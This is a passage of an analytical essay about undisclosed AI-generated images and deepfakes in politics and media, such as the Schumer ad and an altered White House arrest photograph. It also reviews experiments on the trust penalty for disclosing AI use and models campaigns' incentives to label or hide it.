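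*Trump, DeSantis camps trade blows over AI-generated images of ex-president hugging Fauci* (Elkind and Murray, 2023) quotes the Trump side's response: "Fake images from a fake campaign for a fake candidate." According to VERIFY, a fact-checking service, the DeSantis account then posted another video with a joke disclaimer, and Christina Pushaw, a senior campaign staffer, pointed out that Trump had posted AI images attacking DeSantis. Her answer amounted to saying that everybody does it, but hardly any campaign had used AI images by then, about six months after ChatGPT's release, so it cannot have described a settled practice.

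During the 2024 campaign, Trump shared pictures suggesting that the singer Taylor Swift and her fans supported him, and wrote that he accepted. Some were AI-generated images of young women in pro-Trump T-shirts, and one item was labeled "satire". Trump later said that other people had made them. Swift mentioned the false endorsement when she backed his opponent, Kamala Harris. The set is ambiguous because a woman in a slogan T-shirt looks realistic and singers do endorse candidates.

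Fortune (2024) reported that Trump's campaign also said it did not "engage or utilize" the tools of any AI company. That denial covered making AI images but not sharing them. In the same report, Adam Schiff, then a Democratic congressman, distinguished memes that are obviously parody from material obviously intended to deceive. Neither the Swift pictures nor the cartoonish AI images about migrants eating pets in Springfield, Ohio, fit either category well. Nobody mistook the Springfield images for photographs, but many people thought they helped spread a false story about a community that then received bomb threats.

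Early in his second term, Trump posted an AI video of Gaza rebuilt as a beach resort with a golden statue of himself. Viewers could see that the place did not exist, but they had more trouble knowing what he meant by the video, because he had just proposed that the United States take over Gaza. The filmmaker said he had intended it as satire. Because Trump reposted it without comment, it looked like an advertisement for his proposal.

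That June the White House used an AI likeness of the Ukrainian actress Antonina Khizhnyak in an Instagram video promoting a tax bill. OECD's *White House Uses AI-Generated Deepfake of Ukrainian Actress in Political Ad* (2025) records that she had not consented, a problem that a label could not have fixed. In July Trump posted a video of Barack Obama under arrest. DW's *Fact check* (2025) called the video clearly fake, but it opened with authentic clips of Obama and other Democrats declaring that no one is above the law, so viewers had to notice where the real footage stopped.

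On 17 October 2025, during a government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which runs the party's Senate campaigns, published a 30-second deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. It showed him grinning and repeating "Every day gets better for us" (WUFT, *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI*, 2025). Schumer had said those words to a reporter for a print interview, but the committee invented the footage, including the grin and the repetition. Newsday notes that the ad had an AI disclaimer on both YouTube and X. The disclaimer was small, and viewers had little reason to look for one because the footage was lifelike and Schumer had really said the words.

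The committee's spokesperson, Joanna Rodriguez, mocked people who objected to the use of AI, writing that "AI is here and not going anywhere. Adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose", according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. The committee had nonetheless disclosed its use of AI, so the ad is a deepfake but not a case of non-disclosure. This suggests that the committee no longer hesitated to use AI but still saw some reason to disclose it.

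A day later Trump posted a video in which he wears a crown, flies a jet marked "King Trump" and drops what looks like excrement on protesters. The video would not mislead anyone, even without a disclaimer. Axios' *Trump's AI memes testing limits between satire and misinformation* (2025) reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, defended it as satire. TIME described it as part of a deliberate strategy of combining AI spectacle with the combative, meme-driven style that Trump had used for nearly a decade.

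### The arrest photograph

In January 2026 the White House altered a photograph of a person the government was prosecuting. On January 22, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest against immigration enforcement at a church in Minnesota. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest that shows Levy Armstrong with a neutral expression. About 30 minutes later the White House posted a version on X that shows her crying, which Vice President JD Vance reposted, according to CBS News. The White House caption called her a "far-left agitator" in capital letters, Fortune (2026) reported. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* describes the image as highly realistic, with no watermark or other sign of alteration.

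When CBS asked whether the photograph was altered, the press office sent a link to a post by Kaelan Dorr, a White House spokesman, that read, "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." Levy Armstrong's lawyer called the image "extremely offensive", and the next day Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest.

The comparison with Noem's photograph proves that someone altered the picture, but the evidence about which tool they used is weaker. Google's detector first indicated that Google's own AI had manipulated the image, but a later test with the same detector found it authentic, and Google could not explain the discrepancy to The Intercept (2026). If Noem's department had not published the original, anyone checking the image would have had only the detector's conflicting results and the arrested woman's word.

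The White House had circulated pictures of people crying before. In March 2025 it turned a picture of a woman crying in handcuffs into a drawing in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. In July it posted an AI-altered photograph of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman. Common Dreams calls pictures of sobbing targets "a house style of sorts" for the account. Viewers could tell that the Ghibli picture was a drawing, but by January 2026 the White House was treating a doctored news photograph as the same sort of joke.

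### Posts during a war

Trump's position can also make an unconvincing fake believable. On 30 August 2026 he posted an AI video with a caption about Kharg Island, which has important Iranian oil-export facilities, being "blown to smithereens". The United States and Iran had exchanged strikes a few hours earlier, for the first time since July. Lrytas' *D. Trumpas paskelbė DI sukurtą vaizdo įrašą* (2026), a Lithuanian account of a Reuters report, says that Trump gave no further details and that it was unclear whether he was threatening the island or describing an attack in progress. Irish Examiner's *Trump posts AI video of Iran's Kharg in 'smithereens'* (2026) says there was still no evidence of an attack several hours later.

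Many viewers probably realised that AI had made the explosions, but that didn't tell them whether the island was under attack. An anonymous user who posted the same clip would have had little credibility, whereas Trump could order such a strike and would be among the first to know of it. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) confirmed that the president had posted the video and added that no reports indicated a real attack. Besides a label saying that AI made the video, viewers needed a statement that no attack had happened.

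On 15 November Trump posted a video of American service members kneeling in prayer on a runway. Lead Stories had identified it as AI-generated in April, when it was circulating on TikTok (Willis, 2026, *Trump drops ‘absolutely sickening’ AI troop video*). Fact-checkers rarely check videos that nobody believes, so some viewers had presumably thought it was real. The president's staff could have found the April article with a quick search, but there is no evidence that anyone looked.

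Later that month Trump reposted a video from Vietnam in which a deepfake of the voice of Rachel Maddow, a television host and persistent critic, praised him. Maddow called it out herself, according to Comic Sands' *Rachel Maddow Has Blunt Response After Trump Shares 'AI Slop' Video* (2026). A cloned voice has no visual errors such as odd hands or blurred signs, so the main clue was that Maddow would not have said it. That clue helps only people who know her opinions.

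In November and December Trump also shared obvious fantasies. *Trump shares animated AI video saying “Michelle Obama is a man”* (Gibbs, 2026) describes a cartoon White House briefing at which professional fighters attack reporters. On 3 December Trump reposted a film in which Ronald Reagan shows him an America where Joe Biden is still president. *Trump Questions Becoming President in AI Video* (James, 2026) notes that the film's makers describe their videos as satire. Three days later he shared an apparently AI-generated clip of talking babies with the comment "So cute!!!", according to Raw Story's *'So cute!' Trump gushes over seemingly fake video of talking babies* (2026). Each post is harder to judge because the same account also publishes real announcements, so his followers can't assume that any strange video is a cartoon.

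### Democrats, supporters and foreign governments

In 2025, Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, began imitating President Trump's posting style, including the capital letters and AI-generated pictures. One picture showed Newsom's face on Mount Rushmore. He told critics that anyone bothered by his posts should be bothered by the president's. The pictures were fantasies meant to parody Trump, so the lack of an AI label did little harm. But Newsom's reply has the same weakness as Pushaw's in 2023, because it defends one person's conduct by pointing to another's.

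Andrew Cuomo, a Democrat who ran for mayor of New York as an independent in 2025, labeled his AI ads. One showed Cuomo doing jobs he was unsuited to, and his opponent, Zohran Mamdani, attacked him for using AI when the city was full of production crews looking for work, Gizmodo reported. A later ad portrayed Mamdani's supporters as criminals, among them a pimp and a wife beater, and drew accusations of racism. Cuomo's spokesman said that a junior staffer had posted an unapproved draft, which the campaign removed after five minutes, according to TheWrap's *Cuomo Attacked for AI-Made Mamdani Ad With ‘Racist’ Imagery*. The video had an AI label, according to 404 Media's *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video*, so the mistake the spokesman described was not a failure to disclose.

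Candidates can also share synthetic media that other people made. In the 2026 California primaries, Spencer Pratt became widely known partly through AI videos of himself and his opponents, often in scenes that resembled comic books. FiftyPlusOne reports that fans made many of them and that Pratt shared them on his own pages. This divides the responsibility, because the fans have no campaign to answer for and the candidate can say he didn't make the videos. But voters who saw them on Pratt's pages got them from Pratt, and he could have added a line about their origin.

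Politicians elsewhere have responded to similar complaints in different ways. In the Netherlands, shortly before the 2025 election, journalists revealed that two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom were behind a Facebook page that published hostile AI images of Frans Timmermans, the leader of the main left-wing alliance. Wilders publicly apologised to Timmermans. In Argentina that year, on the eve of a Buenos Aires election, accounts friendly to President Javier Milei spread a deepfake in which the former president Mauricio Macri appeared to withdraw his party's candidate. Viewers could easily have believed the video, and had at most a day to find out that it was false. Milei, who had not made it, called Macri a crybaby and presented the complaint as an attack on free expression.

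Iranian propagandists made fantasy videos that viewers could recognize as unreal without a label. A group called the Explosive News Team published AI-generated films that show Trump as a LEGO figure, according to 404 Media (2026). *Slopaganda Comes of Age*, in New Lines Magazine, describes one in which he sinks into a pile of Epstein files to a rap track.

### Two magazines, and how senders respond when challenged

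Readers may reasonably expect magazines to be stricter than a campaign, because magazines sell their judgement about what to print. In 2023 the technology site Futurism revealed that *Sports Illustrated* had published product reviews under the names of writers who did not exist, with AI-generated portraits. People involved told Futurism that AI had also written some of the text. The publisher, the Arena Group, blamed a contractor, AdVon Commerce, which insisted that humans had written the articles. Arena removed them and ended the partnership. Readers could not have known that the writers were invented, so the portraits meet all three conditions for undisclosed fabrication even if AdVon was right about the text.

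*Vogue*'s case was milder. In 2025 its American edition ran an advertisement for the clothing brand Guess that featured an AI-generated model. Small print named the agency that had produced it with AI. Critics thought the notice was too easy to miss and that such models would take work from real ones. *Vogue* replied that it was an advertisement, not an editorial choice. That is true, but the magazine decides which advertisements to accept, and Guess was paying partly for its name.

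| Case | Did the sender state AI use? | Could a viewer take it for real? | Response to criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeSantis campaign's Trump and Fauci pictures, 2023 | No | Yes | Joke disclaimer; Trump had done it too |
| *Sports Illustrated* author portraits, 2023 | No | Yes | Removed the articles, ended the contract |
| Trump's Swift pictures, 2024 | No, though one item was marked satire | Ambiguous | Others had made them |
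| Guess advertisement in *Vogue*, 2025 | In small print | Yes | It was an advertisement |
| Senate Republicans' Schumer ad, 2025 | Yes, a small notice | Yes | "Adapt & win" |
| Cuomo's ad about Mamdani, 2025 | Yes | Ambiguous | Blamed a junior staffer, deleted it |
| Dutch pictures of Timmermans, 2025 | No | Ambiguous | Party leader apologised |
| White House arrest photograph, 2026 | No | Yes | "The memes will continue" |
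| Trump's Kharg Island video, 2026 | No | Ambiguous | No details given |

Even Trump's White House sometimes backed down over synthetic media. In February 2026 Trump posted a 62-second video about voting machines that ended with two seconds of Barack and Michelle Obama depicted as apes. The White House first explained it as a reference to *The Lion King*, according to The Washington Times (2026). The post was gone by the next morning, after both parties condemned it, according to *AI-generated content in American politics*. In April Trump deleted a picture of himself as Jesus and said he had thought it showed him as a doctor.

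Both retreats followed complaints that the images were racist or blasphemous. Nobody mistook the depiction of the Obamas as apes for a real image, and a label would not have satisfied the critics. Cuomo's ad came down for similar reasons. These deletions show that public anger can still make a politician withdraw a post, but not that anyone enforces a duty to disclose. The arrest photograph is a better test of that duty, because the main complaint was that the White House had passed off an altered image as a record of an arrest. The White House did not back down. *Sports Illustrated* did, but it had subscribers and advertisers to lose and could blame a contractor.

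### Testing the defence that the fake is obvious

Senders usually defend these posts as jokes, as obvious fakes, as protected speech, or as some mixture of the three. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York in 2026, combined the first two defences when Democrats complained that his unlabelled AI video broke a state law, which exempts satire. He said that people found the video humorous and liked satire.

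Jasmine Crockett's toddler cartoon is the easiest case for all three. The video, which she posted in December 2025, shows her as a baby accusing a baby Trump of rigging elections in Texas. It came from Diaper Diplomacy, a YouTube channel that often turns public figures into children, according to The Texas Tribune. No viewer could mistake the cartoon for camera footage, and mocking a president is central to what free speech protects. An AI label on it does no harm but gives viewers almost no information they need.

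Viewers can see that a cartoon is unreal, but they may need a label to know that it was made with AI, since a human animator could have drawn it. When City & State (2025) ran cartoon images from New York politicians through detection tools, two academics warned that no tool could analyse cartoons reliably. Whether AI was used may not matter to viewers who care only about deception, but it matters to those who share Mamdani's concern for production crews, and "everyone can see it's fake" doesn't address that concern.

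Unlike the cartoon, the arrest photograph gave viewers no sign that it was false. Calling it a meme describes how people share pictures, not what this one shows. Levy Armstrong had not cried, and viewers could get the joke, if there was one, only if they already knew that.

Many people on X said at once that the image looked manipulated. This is the best evidence that the fake was obvious, but some of them were probably comparing it with Noem's version, which had already been public for half an hour, and people who believed the picture had no reason to comment on its authenticity. A fake can also mislead many people even if most viewers see through it. The Schumer ad drew almost 500,000 views on X on its first day. If, hypothetically, 3% of those views came from people who overlooked the notice and took the footage for real, the post would have created about 15,000 mistaken impressions that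 day. Angie Holan, a fact-checker, told The Texas Tribune that many people take parody literally, so she would expect almost any fake to mislead some viewers.

The obviousness defence also gives no reason to leave off the label. If everyone already knows that a picture is fake, a short notice reveals nothing, and the sender loses little by adding it, perhaps some of the comedy. If the notice would change what viewers believe, the fake was not obvious. A sender can still object that labels make audiences trust the rest of the message less, but that is a different argument, and a sender who makes it accepts that the label has an effect.

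Free speech is a defence against punishment, so it can explain why a government should not fine Crockett for her cartoon, and it is a serious objection to some disclosure laws. It doesn't settle whether a sender ought to tell people how a picture was made, since a person may have a legal right to say something misleading and still deserve criticism for it. The free speech argument is weaker still for the arrest photograph, because the speaker was the government that had arrested the woman in the picture and was prosecuting her. Many people also rely on the government for an accurate account of what its agents did.

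The damage can extend to genuine recordings. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen told Michigan Public (2026) that the spread of AI material in elections lets people caught by real evidence claim that the video or audio is fake. Governments can use the same excuse. If officials publish altered pictures of arrests as memes, people have more reason to doubt the government's real ones, and officials can more easily dismiss an authentic arrest video they dislike as fake.

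## What disclosure costs the person who discloses

Even when a fake isn't obvious, its sender can object that a label would make people trust the message less. Researchers have tested this with tens of thousands of participants, usually by showing two groups the same material and telling only one that AI helped make it. The trust or support that a sender loses by disclosing AI use is called the disclosure penalty. Many experiments have found a penalty, but its size varies widely, and some careful studies have found none.

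### The penalty for admitting it

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona published the best-known series of experiments in 2025, with 13 experiments and more than 5,000 participants, according to Ober (2025) in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their ads disclosed AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when the sender said that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed the output, and it also fell among people who used AI often. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a paper on research summaries, reports a smaller drop among people with a favourable view of AI.

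Trust fell most when someone else exposed the AI use. A sender therefore chooses between a certain, moderate loss of trust from disclosing it and a larger loss if they hide it and are caught.

Schilke and Reimann tried to explain the penalty in a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* They asked 94 people to imagine working for a warehouse company and to read a dismissal letter from its managing director to a colleague. Half saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the rest saw only a spinning loading wheel. Average trust in him was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a gap of 0.46 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who had not seen the disclosure would trust him more than a random person who had about 63% of the time. With so few participants, the true gap could be close to zero or nearly twice as large, though a replication found the same pattern.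 A dismissal letter is also a harsh test, because most people would want their boss to write one himself.

Participants who saw the disclosure rated the director's methods as less typical, and therefore considered him less committed and less authentic. If the penalty arises because AI use seems unusual, it should shrink as AI use becomes common. In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann write that it is unclear whether this will happen.

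Newer results are mixed. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* reports two trust games from 2025, in which players could gain or lose real money by trusting a stranger. Players who learned that a stranger had used AI to help write to them mostly did not trust that person less. The researchers suggest that people now assume others use these tools, so an admission no longer surprises them. *Man vs. machine* (2026) reports an experiment in eleven countries, which also found that readers did not distrust AI-generated research blog posts when told where they came from.

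Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026). People rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped write it, and none of the remedies the researchers tried reliably removed the effect. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business. Readers of a poem or a story may care more about having a human author than readers of a research summary do, so the penalty could last longer for creative writing.

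*When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a 2026 review of journalism studies, found no uniform penalty either. It suggests that readers may still believe an article but trust the newspaper less for using AI. That would explain part of the disagreement between studies, since Schilke and Reimann measured trust in a person and other researchers measured belief in a text. The evidence also comes from few countries. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that the main penalty studies it reviews used American, Dutch and British samples. It also notes that in advertising the effect went in both directions.

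### Headlines, pictures and campaign ads

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, the standard experiment on labelled news, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed 4,976 people in the United States and Britain headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Half of the headlines were true, and ChatGPT had rewritten half of them. An "AI-generated" label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a "False" label. The effect of the "AI-generated" label was about the same for true and false headlines, and for human-written headlines labelled by mistake.

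A second experiment in the same paper showed why. The researchers told some participants that the label meant a journalist had written the article and AI had only polished it. They told others that AI had produced a first draft from the journalist's sources, or that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. The label lowered ratings only among people who read the last definition or none. Readers who see a label without a definition evidently assume that no human was involved. This is more encouraging for honest users than Schilke and Reimann's finding that softer wording doesn't prevent the loss of trust, but it concerns belief in a headline, which is a smaller commitment than trust in a person.

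Those headlines came from a version of ChatGPT that is now several generations old, and newer studies have tested images and video. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed misleading AI images to 7,579 Americans in late 2023. In the first of their two experiments, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations and barely changed people's willingness to share it. In April 2025 Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found a larger drop, of 0.27 standard deviations, in how authentic the image seemed to 877 German Instagram users. The two studies differed in country, date and question, so comparing them can't establish whether the effect of labels is growing. An October 2026 paper on AI-generated videos, *From AI labels to trust*, found that a label made videos seem less authentic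 but did not directly change trust or willingness to share.

For politicians, the main evidence is still a 2024 test by New York University's Center on Technology Policy. More than 1,000 people watched political ads by fictional candidates, and they rated candidates as less trustworthy and less appealing when their ads carried an AI disclaimer, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. Attack ads hurt their own sponsors most. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the centre, said that viewers rated the attacked candidate as more trustworthy and appealing than the one who had made the ad. The press reports give no effect sizes. Viewers also had no loyalty to the invented candidates, so the penalty for a well-known politician could be much smaller.

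Engadget saw the result as a fair response to candidates who try to mislead voters, and if viewers were punishing deception, the label worked as intended. But participants from both parties also wanted a disclaimer on every ad that used AI, even for innocuous purposes. If voters ask for labels but rate candidates lower for using them, campaigns have a good reason to leave them off.

In October 2024 the consultants' association AAPC, which had condemned deepfakes the year before, told its members that AI could produce persuasive ads but that labelling requirements "might limit the impact" (AAPC, 2024). Two years later, only about a quarter of the AI ads that researchers identified had a disclaimer. Campaigns may have had other reasons to leave it off, including indifference, but the 2024 result had given them a commercial one.

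### Labels that leave persuasion unchanged

An AI label can reduce trust in the sender without making the message less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a short argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing.

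The messages moved support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so a large effect is very unlikely. Nearly everyone shown the AI label believed it, which rules out the explanation that they missed it. Older participants reacted somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human one.

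The researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people hold firm views, and the messages relied on evidence and expert opinion. Readers can accept a sound argument from any source, but viewers of an attack ad have to decide whether to believe a claim about a person's character, often based on a picture. Gallegos and colleagues' result therefore does not transfer easily to campaigns. The result also dates from July 2024, and public attitudes to AI may have changed since.

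Deepfakes can influence people who know the videos are fake. Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people, who watched deepfake videos of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offence. Many participants relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, even though they had read a warning that it was fake. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes how deepfakes reduced support for politicians even when viewers suspected the footage was fake, and how fact-checks repaired only part of the damage.

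These experiments measured harm to the person shown, whereas the New York University test compared that person with the sponsor. A labelled attack ad could hurt both candidates. The label would then hurt the sponsor that disclosed honestly without fully protecting the victim, and a campaign that cared only about damaging its opponent might accept the harm to itself.

### Why unlabelled content looks more authentic

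Labelling only some AI-generated pictures can falsely reassure viewers about the unlabelled ones. Psychologists had already found a similar pattern in fact-checking, which they called the implied truth effect, where tagging some stories "False" made untagged false stories seem truer.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether labelling some AI images makes unlabelled images seem more authentic. Participants each rated twelve Instagram-style posts, six with real photographs and six with images made or altered with AI. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label. People in those groups rated the unlabelled images as 0.057 standard deviations more authentic than people who saw no labels did, about a fifth of the label's direct effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports an effect in the same direction in two experiments with 11,044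 people. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for headlines, perhaps because readers do not treat text as a recording of an event.

A fifth sounds harmless, but the total depends on how many images go unlabelled. On Pawelczyk and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered an AI image's perceived authenticity by 0.091, and the presence of labels raised that of an unlabelled image by 0.019. If a platform labels a share r of its AI images, the average change across all of them is

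−0.091r + 0.019(1 − r)

If about 17% of AI images were labelled, labelling would not change how authentic AI images look on average. Below that rate, it would make them look slightly more authentic on average than having no labels. Instagram labelled 14% of the AI images in the March 2026 audit.

The calculation probably overstates the danger. The increase was larger for real photographs, where it corrects an unfair suspicion. For AI images it was only 0.011 and not statistically significant. That figure puts the break-even rate at about 11%, and Instagram would be just above it. A feed with few labels may also reassure people less than one in which half of the AI images are labeled.

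Real photographs can support false claims too, for instance when someone posts a picture of an old flood as if it happened yesterday. Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States 24 posts and asked whether each claim was true. Participants who saw labels correctly judged false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time, compared with 82.1% for those who saw none. But they were worse at rejecting false claims with human-made photographs and less willing to believe true claims with AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have read "AI-generated" as "false" and a missing label as "true", although the labels don't indicate whether a claim is true.

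The same team gave one group a labelling system that missed some AI images, and its members more often believed the posts with those images. People who hide their AI use therefore benefit when others disclose it, because accurate labels on other pictures make their own unlabelled ones a little more convincing.

### Why silence does not give a sender away

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a seller who can prove a product's quality may be unable to gain by staying silent.

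Suppose sellers offer goods whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each seller knows the value of her own goods and can prove it at no cost, but cannot lie about it. If buyers offer every silent seller the average, 50, everyone with goods worth more will prove it. The remaining sellers' goods now average 25, so buyers lower their offer to 25, and everyone with goods worth more than that proves it too. This continues until only the seller of worthless goods has any reason to stay silent. Because buyers assume that a silent seller's goods are worthless, the other sellers disclose without a law requiring it.

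If this applied to political ads, campaigns with real footage would prove that it was real, and voters would assume that every other ad was synthetic. It fails because most silent campaigns have nothing to confess. AI ads made up less than 2% of campaign ad spending in 2026, and about 27% of them had a disclaimer. If 2% of all ads used AI, the chance that an ad without a disclaimer used AI would be

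(0.02 × 0.73) / (1 − 0.02 × 0.27) ≈ 1.5%

A voter who notices that an ad has no disclaimer should be very slightly less suspicious that it used AI. Researchers probably missed many AI ads, but even if 20% of ads had used AI, the chance that an ad without a disclaimer used it would be only about 15%.

The audience also has no way to check whether AI was used. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, sellers can prove what they know, but a campaign can hardly prove that it did not use AI, because most genuine pictures carry no signed record and anyone can write "real footage" under a fake. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, AI wrote every message. Among participants who received no information about the author, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure, so readers could infer almost nothing from the missing label.

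When AI use is common, readers can suspect even authors who wrote every word themselves. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a paper on Amazon reviews, argues that readers there can suspect any title because no book comes with proof of its origin. Honest disclosure has some value in these conditions. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites an experiment with research abstracts in which readers who saw no disclosure statement speculated about who had written the text, while a statement ended the speculation and raised trust. That trust can matter to scientists because they put their names to their work and colleagues may question them about it. An anonymous account posting a fake war video has no reputation to protect, so it gains nothing from disclosing.

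The economists' argument could apply again if proof became easy to provide. If nearly every phone signed its photographs and every platform displayed the signature, an unsigned picture would start to look suspicious. That suspicion would fall on people with older phones and on witnesses who remove the signed record to protect themselves.

### Two campaigns with a choice

Because campaigns can safely stay silent about using AI, each can gain by hiding it, even if both would be better off disclosing. With invented numbers, the prisoner's dilemma described earlier takes this form.

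In a hypothetical race, two rival campaigns each release one AI ad. An undisclosed ad gains its sponsor 3 points of support and takes 3 from the rival, while a disclosed ad gains 1 and takes 1. Each undisclosed ad also damages public trust in political advertising, which lowers each campaign's support by 1.5 points. If campaign A hides its AI use and campaign B discloses, A's support changes by 3 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 points and B's by 1 − 3 − 1.5 = −3.5. If both hide it, each campaign's support changes by 3 − 3 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −3.

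| | B discloses | B does not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| A discloses | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3.5, B: 0.5 |
| A does not disclose | A: 0.5, B: −3.5 | A: −3, B: −3 |

Campaign A does 0.5 points better by not disclosing its use of AI, whether or not Campaign B discloses. A gets 0.5 instead of 0 if B discloses, and −3 instead of −3.5 if B does not. The same is true of B, so both hide their use of AI and end up 3 points worse off than if both had disclosed.

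A penalty can reverse the choice. If p is the chance of being caught and F is the cost of being caught, disclosure pays when

p × F > 0.5

With a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty F has to exceed 5, which is more than the ad could gain. With a 2% chance, it has to exceed 25. The penalty could be a fine, or the extra loss of trust that Schilke and Reimann found when someone else exposes a person's AI use. Doubling the chance of being caught, p, halves the necessary F, so better detection would help as much as harsher punishment.

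The incentive to hide also depends on how much a label weakens an ad. If a disclosed ad gains its sponsor d points, hiding AI use helps the sponsor only when 3 − d − 1.5 is above zero, or when d is below 1.5. The label would have to remove more than half of the ad's value. If Gallegos and colleagues' result held for campaign ads, d would stay near 3 and both campaigns would disclose out of self-interest. If the New York University result is closer to the truth, d could be very low or even negative for an attack ad. Campaigns' beliefs about how much a label weakens an ad matter as much as the true effect, because a consultant who overestimates it will hide AI use for no good reason.

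The problem gets worse with more campaigns. In the example, each undisclosed ad does 3 points of damage to public trust, and its sponsor bears half. If ten campaigns shared that damage equally, the sponsor would bear only 0.3 and gain 3 − 1 − 0.3 = 1.7 by hiding. At a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed 17 to deter hiding.

### The case against labelling everything

The example assumes that disclosure is worth having. Several objections apply to a rule that would require it for every use of AI.

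The most common objection to disclosure concerns trivial uses of AI. Höltervennhoff and colleagues held five focus groups with 18 people. Some saw no need to label background enhancements or filters, since people have used ordinary filters for years without a label. Others wanted a label on any AI edit, because changing a few pixels can change what a picture means. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) reports the same difficulty in tests of a disclosure form for academic papers. Authors asked for a clear threshold, and one would disclose AI use only "if it was substantial".

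A rule can exempt minor AI edits, as YouTube's does, and a label can describe what the AI did. The penalty Altay and Gilardi found disappeared when readers learned that AI had only polished the text, which suggests that a short explanation would protect people who make minor use of AI better than a bare tag. More detail may not always help. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod and Cools (2026) compared no disclosure, one line and a detailed note on news articles and found that only some disclosures reduced trust. The study had 40 participants, too few to settle how long the note should be.

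A second worry is label fatigue. If nearly every post has an AI label, people may stop noticing it, even on a fabricated video of an arrest. Most of the experiments cannot test this, because participants typically finished in about ten minutes or less. Some evidence suggests that viewers already treat any label as a general warning to be careful. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the labels "Misleading" and "AI-generated" reduced perceived authenticity by almost the same amount. However, Wittenberg and colleagues found that a label combining both messages reduced belief more than the AI label usually did, by 0.34 standard deviations. That supports keeping stronger warnings for the riskiest fakes, as Meta's rules do.

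Satirists object that a label spoils the joke. Like the defence that a fake is obvious, this objection justifies an exemption for plain fantasy but not for realistic satire. A label may also harm satire less than satirists expect, since a few of the focus-group participants said it would not change their view of content they considered harmless.

A study described by The Debrief found that disclosing AI use made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. A health agency could therefore lose readers by disclosing that it used AI to illustrate sound advice, while a fraudster who disclosed AI use might gain readers. Altay and Gilardi propose labeling false content as false, but that requires the same slow human checking as harm labels.

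The best-supported objection to disclosure is that it penalises honest people. A designer who admits to using AI loses clients' trust, while a rival who hides it keeps that trust unless exposed. Schilke and Reimann warn that this can encourage people to conceal their use of AI even when the quality of the work is the same. Some people who hardly used AI are also stigmatised, such as the photographers whose retouched pictures Meta labelled "Made with AI" in 2024.

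Supporters of disclosure can answer that people who disclose are penalized partly because so few others do. If many people use AI but only a few admit it, those few look unusual, and Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that the loss of trust begins there. General disclosure would show how common AI use is and could reduce the penalty. Schilke and Reimann recommend that employers make AI use seem normal and legitimate.

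That answer works only if most people comply. Several authors in the DAISY study described disclosure as an "honour" system, because nobody could verify what they wrote. A compulsory rule without checks would penalize honest people more often, while dishonest people would still not disclose. Universal disclosure is therefore hardest to defend for private, low-stakes uses such as a chatbot-drafted email, where detection is nearly impossible and the reader loses little by not knowing. The case for disclosure is much stronger for realistic pictures and recordings of public events, where a viewer may act on a false belief, and where journalists, opponents and the people depicted have a motive to expose a fake and sometimes have the evidence to do so.

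## Whether use by high-status people makes non-disclosure acceptable

A campaign deciding whether to label an AI ad can look at what happened to others who left the label off. The most prominent of them is the president of the United States, who has posted unlabelled synthetic media for years. It is tempting to conclude that his example makes non-disclosure acceptable for everyone else. That argument has four premises:

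1. Many people see high-status adopters use synthetic media without disclosing it.
2. They infer that non-disclosure is common or that others tolerate it.
3. This belief changes what they accept or what they do.
4. The change outweighs any backlash.

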